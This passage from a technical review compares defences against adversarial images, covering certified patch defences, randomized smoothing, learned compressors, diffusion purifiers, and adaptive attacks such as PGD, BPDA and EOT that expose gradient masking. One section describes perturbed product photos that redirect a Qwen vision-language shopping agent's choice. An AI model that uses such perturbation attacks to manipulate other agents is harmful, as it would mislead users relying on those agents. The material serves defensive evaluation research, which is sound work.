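The certificate applies when the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one first-round mask covers it, and the classifier labels that masked picture correctly. A unanimous first-round answer must therefore be correct.

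If the answers differ, a wrong minority answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the correct answer. A correct minority answer does pass, because the mask that covered the patch leaves only clean pixels for the second round. If no minority answer passes, the majority answer must be correct. This argument holds even if the attacker knows the entire procedure.

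On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues' PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended classifier. The best earlier certified defence had reached 26.0% certified accuracy and 54.6% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser certified 89.1% of images against a patch covering 2.4%.

The learned part matters here too, because the classifier must recognise pictures with large areas missing. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser with two ordinary traffic-sign classifiers and certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of pictures. After the classifiers were trained on masked pictures, PatchCleanser certified 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Without that training, PatchCleanser slightly lowered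 accuracy against real patches, from 76.1% to 72.8% on one classifier. The proof works for any classifier, but a defender who cannot retrain may get very little from it.

### Small radii

The most serious objection to smoothing is that it certifies only small changes. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, alters each value by about a third of one level out of 255. A change of 4/255 to every value, the usual budget on ImageNet, has length 6.1. Hedayatnia and colleagues report results for ImageNet only up to a radius of 3.0, where certified accuracy was 29%.

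On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of pictures at radius 1.75, just large enough to include every change of up to 8/255 per value. The leading adversarially trained model has a far higher measured accuracy of 73.71%, but that is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and the certificate also covers many changes that exceed 8/255 in some values. Even so, no smoothing result here certifies anything close to the accuracy that adversarial training appears to achieve.

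Adding more noise does not solve the problem, because it lowers accuracy on clean images. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, a classifier that scores 88.6% on ImageNet undefended fell to 82.8% clean accuracy with noise at σ = 0.25 and to 60.0% at σ = 1.

Supporters reply that a radius allows larger changes to individual values when the attacker alters fewer of them. A change of length 1.0 can alter 1,000 values by eight levels each, or one value by the full 255. Cohen and colleagues also point out that high-resolution pictures remain recognisable under stronger noise, so larger radii are possible for them. Finally, the radius is calculated for the worst possible classifier, and a real one may withstand larger changes than anyone can prove.

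### Many model calls

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, and 0.15 seconds to classify one without a certificate by taking a vote over 100 noisy copies. A defender could therefore certify a test set in advance and use the faster vote in deployment. But that vote abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures. An attacker can also force abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius by bringing the two leading classes close to a tie.

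Diffusion models require more computation. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, report that one multi-step method took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet picture using 10,000 copies. They trained one network to both denoise and classify. This network improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 5.3 points over the method of Carlini and colleagues and cut computation by a factor of 85. However, the defender has to train this network instead of simply adding a denoiser to an existing classifier.

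Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid most of the model calls by estimating mathematically how noise affects the classifier's output. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. They say the method preserves the formal guarantee, but the estimate treats the network as linear near the picture, an assumption ordinary smoothing does not need. Their confidence bound covers sampling error but not errors in this approximation, so the certificate's reliability depends on how accurate the approximation is.

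PatchCleanser needs less computation but is still slow for video. It took 0.67 seconds per ImageNet picture with 36 masks. With fewer, larger masks it took 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies the same two rounds of masking to values inside the network in order to reduce the computation.

### One kind of change

Each certificate covers only the kind of change it was designed for. The certificate from Gaussian smoothing covers changes up to a certain total length (L2 norm), so it does not cover a large patch or a rotation. PatchCleanser's certificate does not cover faint noise across the whole picture or a patch larger than the defender expected.

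Where the noise is added also matters. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) explains that adding noise to features computed from a recording certifies robustness to changes in those features, not to changes in the sound itself. The numbers can look better even though the guarantee covers something the attacker does not directly control.

Other fixed steps can cover other changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that different noise distributions certify differently shaped sets of changes, and *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) extends smoothing to changes in a picture's meaningful features. Xiang and colleagues showed that masks of six shapes can cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2% for squares alone, 49.8% for all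 such rectangles, and 45.8% for two 1% patches at once.

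## Whether a learned transformation protects better than a fixed one in the same test

Most of the scores so far come from different pictures, budgets and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank learned transformations against fixed ones. Two studies tested both kinds side by side, including against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In August 2025 Räber and colleagues compared JPEG with five learned compressors on ImageNet. In November 2026 Lin and colleagues compared JPEG, colour rounding and added noise with several diffusion purifiers as defences for an agent that shops on web pages. In both studies the best learned transformation clearly beat every fixed one against adaptive attacks, but some learned transformations did no better than JPEG.

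### Six compressors on ImageNet

Räber and colleagues placed each compressor in front of a standard ResNet-50 classifier, which scores about 81% on clean pictures without a defence. They ran most of the tests on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures.

JPEG and two of the learned compressors, Hyperprior and ELIC, are designed only to make files small while keeping the image close to the original. HiFiC is also designed to make the image look realistic. The last two, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable realism setting. Iwai, Miyazaki and Omachi (2024) designed CRDR, which they describe in *Controlling Rate, Distortion, and Realism*, so that one network could replace the several that engineers otherwise train for different file sizes.

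The researchers used six attacks:

- **Unaware PGD** attacks the classifier alone.
- **White-box PGD** follows the gradient through the compressor and the classifier. For JPEG, the researchers replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation.
- **BPDA with the identity** is the simplest form of BPDA.
- **BPDA with a trained stand-in** uses the gradient of a second network, which the researchers trained to imitate the compressor.
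- **An attack on the compressor alone** looks for the change that most increases the difference between a picture and its reconstruction.
- **The adaptive realism attack**, for MRIC and CRDR, takes its gradient from whichever realism setting gives the attacker the best result, even if the defender uses another.

PGD ran for ten steps unless stated otherwise, and the attack with the trained stand-in ran for 100. The table gives percentage accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

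| Compressor | Clean pictures | Unaware PGD | White-box PGD | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 1.0 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 58.8 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 34.5 |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8 | 51.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
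| MRIC, high realism | 63.1 | 59.3 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

MRIC's scores are less certain than CRDR's, because the researchers did not try either form of BPDA on it.

JPEG did better than high-realism CRDR against the unaware attacker with the first classifier, mainly because it damages clean pictures less. CRDR did better with the second classifier, a vision transformer, where it kept 62.3% and JPEG kept 36.9%. CRDR also did better with both classifiers against the strongest attack, keeping about 27% on the vision transformer, compared with less than 1% for JPEG.

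JPEG lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points in this test and high-realism CRDR by about 19, so JPEG could have been set to compress more. An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that this would not have helped much. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) tried eight JPEG qualities from 5 to 95 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an attack that followed the gradient through JPEG. At 8/255, the best JPEG quality kept only about 22% accuracy with ResNet-50 and 5% with the vision transformer, while ELIC kept just under 30% and about 20%.

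### Scores that came from useless gradients

Hyperprior looked like the best defence in the study by a wide margin under white-box PGD, keeping 78.8% accuracy, as much as on clean pictures. Yet an attacker who did not know Hyperprior was there cut accuracy to 48.8%, and when an attack with less information does better, that is a sign of gradient masking. Räber and colleagues then replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers and ran PGD for 400 steps. Accuracy was 79.2%, against 78.9% with the real gradient, so the real gradient was no more useful to the attacker than noise. With a usable gradient from the trained stand-in, the attack cut accuracy to 1.0%.

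A fixed transformation can give misleading results in the same way. In the earlier study, Räber and colleagues compressed each picture with JPEG several times. After five passes, ResNet-50 scored over 90% on the ten-class subset at a perturbation size of 8/255, even though the attack computed gradients through all five passes.

The later study overturned that result. Räber and colleagues applied 50 passes of JPEG to ImageNet images. At a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy was 67.9% when the attack took its gradient through all 50 passes, but only 7.1% when it took the gradient through a single pass. A defence with just one pass kept 5.5% accuracy, so nearly all the benefit of the other 49 came from spoiling the attacker's gradient.

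### What more attack steps do to CRDR

The table gives CRDR's accuracy under white-box PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Ten steps are few for PGD, as the group's longer runs on 5,000 images show.

| Attack steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2 | 36.1 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 20.8 |
| 200 | 7.7 | 19.9 |
| 400 | 7.7 | 19.2 |

JPEG kept 0.3% after 400 steps, so CRDR still protects better than JPEG, but the 34.5% in the main comparison greatly overstates CRDR's protection. The scores barely changed between 200 and 400 steps, which suggests that more steps of the same attack would gain little, though a different attack might gain more. When Räber and colleagues ran CRDR several times in a row, the best attack computed its gradient through fewer passes than the defender used, and they concluded that CRDR still masks gradients to some extent.

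### Is realism the reason?

Räber and colleagues attribute CRDR's advantage to realism. Their best evidence is that robust accuracy rose steadily as they increased realism within one network.

Some of that rise comes from better accuracy on clean pictures, which went from 46% to 62%. But the high-realism setting also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy after 400 attack steps, 31% compared with 17% for the low-realism setting, so realism did more than recover the accuracy lost to compression.

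The researchers also checked whether realism merely makes the attacker's search harder. They measured how much the loss varies around an attacked picture and found a standard deviation of 0.05 for the bare classifier, 0.33 with low-realism CRDR and 0.32 with high-realism CRDR. A jagged loss can hinder a gradient attack, which may explain some of CRDR's robustness, but increasing realism did not make the loss more jagged.

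They also found that the best amount of distortion was higher when realism was higher. Realism may help because a compressor that refills a picture with natural-looking detail can discard more of the original, and more of the perturbation with it.

Realism explains the differences between networks less well. ELIC, HiFiC and high-realism CRDR can be compared fairly because they have nearly the same clean accuracy. HiFiC is trained for realism and ELIC is not, yet HiFiC kept 11.8% accuracy under attack and ELIC kept 16.4%. The paper instead compares HiFiC with Hyperprior, which kept only 1.0%. But HiFiC lowers clean accuracy by about 19 points and Hyperprior by only about 2, so HiFiC probably also discards much more of each picture.

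Liu and Wei's results for diffusion purifiers also count against a general rule that more realistic outputs protect better, because closeness to the distribution of clean pictures was a poor predictor of robust accuracy. Realism helps CRDR and MRIC, but it is not yet known whether it explains the success of other learned transformations.

### CRDR against diffusion purifiers and adversarial training

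Räber and colleagues report robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 of 35.9% for CRDR, 38.7% for DiffPure and 42.2% for a later diffusion purifier by Lee and Kim. Two adversarially trained classifiers scored 33.2% and 28.0%. All the figures except CRDR's come from Lee and Kim's paper. Räber and colleagues say CRDR achieves comparable robustness with much less computation.

That favours CRDR, whose score nearly halves under a longer attack. The group also attacked a nine-step version of Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier at 8/255, with 100 steps of PGD and EOT. They used 64 images that the defended system had classified correctly before the attack. Over the last 50 steps, the system classified about 28% of them correctly on average, which is about 20% of all images after adjusting for its clean accuracy. CRDR scored 8.9% at the same budget and number of steps. Lee and Kim's purifier may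 therefore be about twice as robust, though 64 images are too few for a precise figure. The test took two days on two A100 GPUs.

The result is much clearer against adversarial training. The two adversarially trained classifiers in the comparison are old, but Räber and colleagues also tested eleven leading ImageNet models from RobustBench. Without any transformation, these models had accuracies between 58.0% and 70.7% under PGD at 4/255. Adding CRDR lowered the accuracy of all eleven, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on clean pictures and by 3.9 to 6.0 points on attacked ones.

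A defender who already has a robust model gains nothing from CRDR. The researchers suggest two explanations but did not test which is right. Compression may remove details that a robust model has learned to use, or the model may have become too specialised in clean ImageNet pictures and pictures with PGD noise.

### An agent that chooses products

Transformations that lower performance on clean images by different amounts are awkward to compare, because a defender can often gain robustness by damaging the picture more. To match the defences on this drop, Lin and colleagues first measured how many points a purifier lost on 200 unattacked pages. Then, from a range of settings for JPEG, colour rounding and added Gaussian noise, they picked the setting of each with the largest drop that did not exceed the purifier's.

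The web-shop task comes from *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), which describes an attack on agents that operate a computer. The Qwen3-VL-8B agent picks one of five products on a 960 by 540 pixel page, and the attacker may alter the photo of one wrong product within the 64/255 budget.

The main purifier is a fast version of Divide-and-Conquer. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Divide and Conquer* that uniform noise needlessly damages parts of a picture that hardly affect the classifier's answer. Their method uses two noise levels and applies the stronger one to the regions the classifier attends to most, which it maps from the classifier's internal activations in a single run. It denoises those regions first, as if filling in missing parts of the picture, using the rest as a guide. Once the noise is equally weak everywhere, it denoises the whole picture normally.

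The original procedure runs the diffusion network 200 times. Lin and colleagues reduced this to four and called the result DC-4. They also cut the page into overlapping tiles to keep its full resolution. DC-4 lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points. The fixed settings that matched this drop were JPEG at quality 60, rounding to 3 bits, and noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels.

For the unaware attacker, the researchers prepared eight perturbations per page against the undefended agent. Five used mainly coarse patterns, and the other three came from a search that included random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. Each defence's score on a page came from the perturbation that hurt it most. The adaptive attacker started from these perturbations and ran 60 more search steps through the defence, with exact gradients for the purifiers and BPDA for JPEG.

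The table gives the percentage of correct choices on 60 pages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Defence | Clean cost | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 (28.3–51.7) | 8.3 (1.7–16.7) |
| Gaussian noise, 16 levels | 3.4 | 39.6 (28.3–51.3) | 12.1 (5.0–20.0) |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 (79.2–94.2) | 57.5 (45.0–70.0) |
| DC-4, more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2 (81.7–95.8) | 80.8 (70.8–90.0) |
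| Diffusion purifier, uniform level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 (75.0–93.3) | 50.8 (38.3–63.3) |

DC-4 also beat the fixed transformations on 273 new pages with different products, keeping 83.2% against the unaware attacker, compared with 44.0% for the best matched fixed transformation. On another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and against only the three hardened perturbations, the scores were 78.3% and 28.3%. JPEG still trailed DC-4 when allowed to do more damage, keeping 68.3% at quality 10 with a loss of 7.5 points.

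The gap between the learned and fixed transformations narrows if the website shrinks and recompresses the photo before the agent sees it, as many sites do. DC-4 then kept 90.8% against the hardened perturbations, while the best matched fixed transformation kept 68.3%, a difference of 22.5 points. On the second model, the difference was 13.3 points.

Whether a learned transformation protects better also depends on the attack. When Lin and colleagues ran the original attack from *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* at 8/255, JPEG and blur kept at least 95.0%, so a purifier could do little better. But *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) reports an attack on web agents that still succeeded more than 75% of the time after JPEG at quality 75, a slight blur or moderate noise. Testing only weak attacks would have made the fixed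 transformations look adequate.

### How far to trust the adaptive scores

When the attacker adapted, DC-4's score fell by 30 points and JPEG's fell by almost 32, from only 40. The intervals for the two adaptive scores are far apart, and a stronger attack would have to lower DC-4's score by another 49 points to bring it down to JPEG's level.

In the first of two checks on the attack, Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart. DC-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0%, and the uniform purifier's from 95.0% to 80.0%. Both starting figures are far above the scores on all 60 pages, so the check must have covered easier pages or a weaker part of the attack. The check is therefore poor evidence that 57.5% is close to DC-4's true robust accuracy. The uniform purifier's fall also shows that 60 steps can be too few.

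In the second check, they varied the budget on 10 pages. DC-4 kept 70% at 8/255, 70% at 16/255 and 75% at 24/255, then fell to 30% at 128/255. The lack of decline up to 24/255 can be a sign of masking, but with 10 pages it may be chance.

The version of DC-4 with more noise outside the mask has the best adaptive score in the table, 80.8%, but neither check included it. That score may reflect better purification or only a harder search for the attacker.

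### A learned purifier that did no better than JPEG

DiffCAP is a diffusion purifier for models that combine vision and language. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, wanted to use as little noise as possible. DiffCAP adds noise in small steps. After each step an image encoder φ turns the noisy picture into a list of numbers, and the noising stops when two successive lists are nearly the same:

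$$\cos\left(\phi(x_{t+\Delta t}),\, \phi(x_t)\right) \ge \tau.$$

Here cos measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. Fu and colleagues set τ to 0.96. A diffusion model then removes the noise.

In their tests, DiffCAP protected much better than a JPEG layer with trainable settings. They scored picture captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. An attack of strength 4/255 by an attacker unaware of the defence cut the score of the model LLaVA from 115.5 to 3.1. The JPEG layer raised it to 77.2, DiffPure to 105.0 and DiffCAP to 116.9.

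On the web-shop pages, accuracy with DiffCAP was only 30.0% against an attacker unaware of the defence, compared with 28.3% for JPEG at quality 95. Both defences lowered accuracy on clean pages by 1.0 point. On the 20 pages where Lin and colleagues ran the adaptive attack against DiffCAP, its accuracy fell from 25.0% to 10.0%. An implementation error is unlikely to explain these results, because their version of DiffCAP came within about a point of the published accuracies on the original datasets.

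The larger budget probably matters more. DiffCAP can stop adding noise as soon as the encoder's output settles, which may be too early to mask a change of 64/255. Lin and colleagues found more generally that noise levels estimated from the picture did no better than a fixed level on these pages. With smaller changes of 8/255 to photographs containing text, DiffCAP raised accuracy from 22.8% to 60.6%, though DC-4 reached 87.6%.

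### Small text

Diffusion purifiers do the most damage where the answer depends on fine detail. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, shrinking the picture first raised DC-4's loss on clean images from 4.0 points to 35.7 (interval 29.5 to 42.0). Lin and colleagues measured a loss of 41.5 points on 1,000 further questions, and 58.8 on the second model. Even on the web-shop pages, where the agent only needs to recognise photos, shrinking caused a loss of 16.5 points.

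Even at full resolution, some runs of the purifier still garble a word. When the researchers averaged the scores of four runs, DC-4 lowered the TextVQA score by 10.8 points. The drop shrank to 4.0 points only when they took the most common answer from 20 runs.

JPEG can be a better choice than DiffPure. In tests by Fu and colleagues, DiffPure lowered LLaVA's accuracy on clean TextVQA pictures from 37.1% to 20.9%, while a trainable JPEG layer lowered it only to 34.6%. Under an unaware attack at 2/255, accuracy was 27.2% with the JPEG layer and 22.0% with DiffPure. At 4/255 the two were about equal.

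### Running time

The table gives processing times per picture or page. The hardware and picture sizes differ between groups of rows, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

| Transformation | Time | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| None, classifier only | 5 ms | RTX 3090 |
| JPEG, with classifier | 8 ms | RTX 3090 |
| ELIC or HiFiC, with classifier | 14 ms | RTX 3090 |
| CRDR | 15 ms | RTX 3090 |
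| Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier | over 36 s | RTX 3090 |
| DiffCAP | 1.1 s | A100 |
| DiffPure | 2.3 s | A100 |
| DC-4, one run on a web page | 1.05 s | H100 |
| Divide-and-Conquer with 200 steps, one run | 45.57 s | H100 |

Learned compressors are only slightly slower than JPEG, but diffusion is much slower, and its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of denoising steps. *NADD* reports 1.2 seconds per ImageNet image for 10 steps of its purifier and 24.7 seconds for 200.

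Fewer steps need not mean much less protection. The 200-step version of Divide-and-Conquer lost as much performance on clean web pages as DC-4 and kept 88.3% against the unaware attacker, less than a point more than DC-4. The times for DC-4 are for one run, but the web-shop scores combine four runs, which take about 4 seconds of computing per page. The 20 runs on TextVQA take about 28 seconds per photograph if they follow one another. A shopping agent that already needs seconds to act could perhaps tolerate the shorter delay, but a system that filters millions of uploads could not easily handle either delay.

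### One network at several settings

Both studies contain comparisons in which the network stays the same and only a setting changes, and these show most directly that being learned is not what protects. Changing CRDR's realism setting moved its robust accuracy from 16.3% to 34.5%. Lin and colleagues ran one diffusion model at several uniform noise levels on the web-shop pages, against the unaware attacker:

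| Noise level | Clean cost | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3 |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7 |

At the lowest level, this large trained network protected the agent no better than JPEG at quality 95, but at level 0.2 it kept three times as many correct choices.

Without a denoiser, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 24 levels also lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points, but kept only 48.3% under attack. With the usual noise schedule, level 0.2 corresponds to noise of about 90 levels relative to the picture's own contrast. The trained denoiser thus let the defender add nearly four times as much noise for the same loss of clean accuracy. Learned compressors seem to benefit in a similar way, since CRDR could discard more of a picture when it was better at generating a natural replacement.

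A learned transformation can replace the detail it removes, although one that changes little, such as Hyperprior or DiffCAP, makes no use of that ability. JPEG cannot replace what it removes. Once the attacker adapted, no fixed transformation in either study protected nearly as well as the best learned ones.

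## How much of a diffusion purifier's protection is randomness

A diffusion purifier normally draws fresh noise each time it runs, so some of its advantage over JPEG may come from the attacker not knowing that noise, and some from cleaning the picture. Cleaning still works against an attacker who knows everything, but an attacker may get past unknown noise by trying again. DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, is the best case for separating the two effects because many groups have measured it since 2022.

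### From 70.6% to 42.8%

Nie and colleagues measured their original 70.6% with AutoAttack, using gradients from the adjoint method. This method estimates the gradient by solving a second differential equation, so the attacker doesn't need to store the purifier's internal values. The gradient is exact in theory, but the solver introduces numerical errors.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) changed both the attack's gradient and its search. They took the gradient from a shortened purifier, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps and so fits in memory. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each step (EOT). Du and colleagues later computed exact gradients through every denoising step instead of using the shortened purifier.

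| Measurement | Gradient | Search | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.4 |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier | AutoAttack | 63.6 |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier | PGD with EOT | 46.8 |
| Du and colleagues, one purification | Exact | PGD with adaptive steps and EOT | 45.7 |
| Du and colleagues, average of 50 purifications | Exact | PGD with adaptive steps and EOT | 42.8 |
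| Du and colleagues, another diffusion model, average of 50 | Exact | PGD with adaptive steps and EOT | 35.3 |

Lee and Kim switched the attack from AutoAttack to PGD and used a new gradient. Together, these changes lowered robust accuracy by about 24 points. The new gradient alone lowered it by only seven, and switching to PGD alone made the attack slightly weaker.

Exact gradients helped the attack less. Du and colleagues scored each of the same 510 pictures using a single purification, and found that ordinary PGD left 50.4% accuracy with the shortened purifier's gradient and 43.5% with the exact one. The attack took 18 minutes per picture with the exact gradient and about four with the shortened purifier's.

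Measured robustness also depends on how evaluators count successful attacks. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) adds a loss on the partly denoised images and reports 46.9% robust accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran the attack and averaged the results over 50 new purifications of each finished adversarial image, accuracy was 61.6%. They warn that if an attack counts as successful the first time a random draw produces an error, the perturbation can get credit for an error caused by chance.

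Scores based on one purification have changed little since 2023. Li and colleagues measured 45.8%, and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) measured 48.1% with exact gradients and 128 draws per step. With about 500 pictures, sampling error alone is around four points in either direction, and Kassis and colleagues used only 256. DiffPure's robust accuracy on this test is therefore probably at most about 45% against an attacker who gets one attempt and does not know the draw.

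### Giving the attacker the draw

To measure how much of this protection would remain if the attacker knew the noise, Liu and Wei fixed the random seeds so that the purifier added the same noise during the attack and the test. Accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 86%. In a similar ImageNet test using BPDA with perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy under attack fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

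If ξ stands for all the noise in one run of the purifier, Liu and Wei split the measured robustness into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(\xi_{\text{attack}}, \xi_{\text{test}}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Rob}(\xi_{\text{test}}, \xi_{\text{test}})}_{\text{genuine}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Residual}(\xi_{\text{attack}}, \xi_{\text{test}})}_{\text{due to randomness}}.$$

The genuine part of a diffusion purifier's protection is the accuracy that remains when the attacker prepares the perturbation with the same noise that the test will use. The residual is the additional accuracy measured when the attacker doesn't know that noise. A better attack prepared without knowing the noise reduces the residual but doesn't change the genuine part.

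Expectation over transformation (EOT) is meant to deal with randomness, but Liu and Wei regard it as a transfer attack, meaning one prepared on one model and used on another. The attacker optimises against the system's average over many random draws, but the system then classifies the picture using a single new draw rather than that average.

Liu and Wei compared the directions of different perturbations using cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones). Perturbations prepared for two different draws of the purifier's randomness had an average similarity of 0.08. A perturbation from EOT had a similarity of 0.17 to the one prepared for the actual test draw. EOT therefore brings the attack closer to the right direction, but most of the perturbation still points in directions that are little use against that draw.

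Liu and Wei propose that each random draw has its own adversarial direction, and that an attack succeeds if it moves the picture far enough in that direction. If the cosine similarity between the perturbation and that direction is 0.17, only 17% of the perturbation's length lies along it. They tested this on an undefended classifier by gradually turning random perturbations towards an adversarial one, for 1,000 pictures. Accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the turn, which fits a fairly sharp threshold. With the purifier in place, attacks closer to the draw's adversarial direction left a smaller residual. But every attack made without knowledge of the draw had a similarity of about 0.2 or less, so the relationship between 0.2 and 1 is untested.

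The 48-point fall from 71.9% to 23.7% overstates what randomness contributes, because the 71.9% was measured under plain PGD, which does not average gradients over random draws. Liu and Wei's own EOT attack, which does, reduced accuracy to 59.3%. Du and colleagues attacked a purifier with the same type of diffusion model, using exact gradients and 20 draws per step, and reduced accuracy to 40.2% when each image was purified once for the test. The 23.7% left when the attacker knows the draw is only about 16 points lower. That difference is approximate because the two studies used different images and implementations, but much of the 48 points seems to reflect a weak attack. The 23.7% is also only an upper limit on the protection that does not depend on randomness, since another group, whose result Liu and Wei cite, fixed the draws and measured 16.8%.

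### How much the purifier shrinks a perturbation

Once the draw is fixed, the purifier is an ordinary function, and Liu and Wei explain its remaining protection by how much it shrinks small changes. For a clean picture x and a small perturbation δ, the first-order expansion is

$$g_\xi(x+\delta) \approx g_\xi(x) + J_\xi(x)\,\delta.$$

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how strongly each output value responds to each input value. The term g_ξ(x) is the purified version of the clean picture. It can differ considerably from x, but the attacker has no influence on it. The attacker affects only the second term, so subtracting the first term and dividing by the length of the perturbation gives the compression rate:

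$$\mathrm{CR}(\delta) = \frac{\lVert g_\xi(x+\delta) - g_\xi(x)\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert} \approx \frac{\lVert J_\xi(x)\,\delta\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

A rate of 1 leaves the perturbation's length unchanged, and a lower rate shrinks it. Liu and Wei average the rate over random perturbations of about the same size as the attack, which requires running the purifier but not computing gradients. With 100 noise steps, the average rate for a standard purifier is 0.231, so a change of 8 levels reaches the classifier with a strength of roughly 1.8 levels.

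Liu and Wei measured the same shrinkage directly. They took many slightly altered copies of a picture, at an average distance of 1.00 from their centre. Purifying them all with the same noise reduced that distance to 0.24. When they purified one picture repeatedly with different noise, the results lay 3.28 from their centre on average, and altering the picture as well hardly changed this spread. The random noise therefore affects the output far more than the perturbation does, which helps to explain why an attacker who doesn't know the noise gets such a poor gradient.

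A simple case shows where the compression comes from. Suppose natural pictures follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σᵢ² along direction i. A denoising step of size h moves a picture towards more probable values, so its coordinate in that direction changes from xᵢ to

$$x_i - \frac{h}{\sigma_i^2}\,(x_i - \mu_i).$$

The step multiplies the distance between two pictures in this direction by 1 − h/σᵢ², which is the compression rate. It strongly compresses directions in which natural pictures vary little, such as pixel-level static, but hardly compresses those in which they vary a lot. This suggests that a good strategy for the attacker is to change the picture in ways that natural pictures differ from one another.

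Liu and Wei compared three versions of the purifier on CIFAR-10. The standard version adds noise and removes it with random denoising steps, the second only denoises, and the third adds noise but denoises without further randomness. The attacker always knows the random draw. The table is ordered from the weakest compression to the strongest.

| Compression rate | Robust accuracy (%) | Version | Noise steps |
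|---|---|---|---|
| 0.641 | 0.1 | Deterministic denoising | 10 |
| 0.552 | 0.1 | Standard | 10 |
| 0.499 | 0.4 | Deterministic denoising | 20 |
| 0.461 | 0.6 | Denoising only | 10 |
| 0.420 | 1.0 | Standard | 20 |
| 0.364 | 2.2 | Deterministic denoising | 50 |
| 0.355 | 3.5 | Denoising only | 20 |
| 0.299 | 8.6 | Standard | 50 |
| 0.281 | 10.9 | Deterministic denoising | 100 |
| 0.248 | 18.5 | Denoising only | 50 |
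| 0.241 | 15.6 | Deterministic denoising | 150 |
| 0.231 | 23.7 | Standard | 100 |
| 0.201 | 35.3 | Standard | 150 |
| 0.195 | 34.9 | Denoising only | 100 |
| 0.177 | 43.0 | Denoising only | 150 |

Accuracy is close to zero until the rate falls to about 0.3, then rises steeply. All three versions follow roughly the same curve, so the rate predicts accuracy better than the number of noise steps does.

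The curve's shape comes from the classifier. For each picture, Liu and Wei measured the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier without a purifier. They predicted that the defended system would withstand an attack whenever the purifier compressed the perturbation to below that size. At 100 noise steps, the predictions were 26.0% for the standard version, 40.9% for denoising only and 10.6% for deterministic denoising. The first two are higher than the measured scores, perhaps because the compression rate is an average over random perturbations, and an attacker can look for directions that the purifier compresses less.

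When Li and colleagues replaced DiffPure's random denoising with deterministic denoising, robust accuracy against an attacker who did not know the initial noise fell from 45.8% to 41.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 90.5% to 93.5%. Deterministic denoising removes randomness that may have confused the attacker, but it also compresses less, so some of the loss in robust accuracy would probably occur even if the attacker knew every random draw.

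### Does a hidden draw count as protection?

Critics of randomness argue that an adversarial perturbation exists for most random draws and that attackers simply fail to find it. By this standard, a robustness score that depends on secret noise reflects gradient masking. Liu and Wei take this view of the residual and recommend purifiers that compress strongly without relying on randomness.

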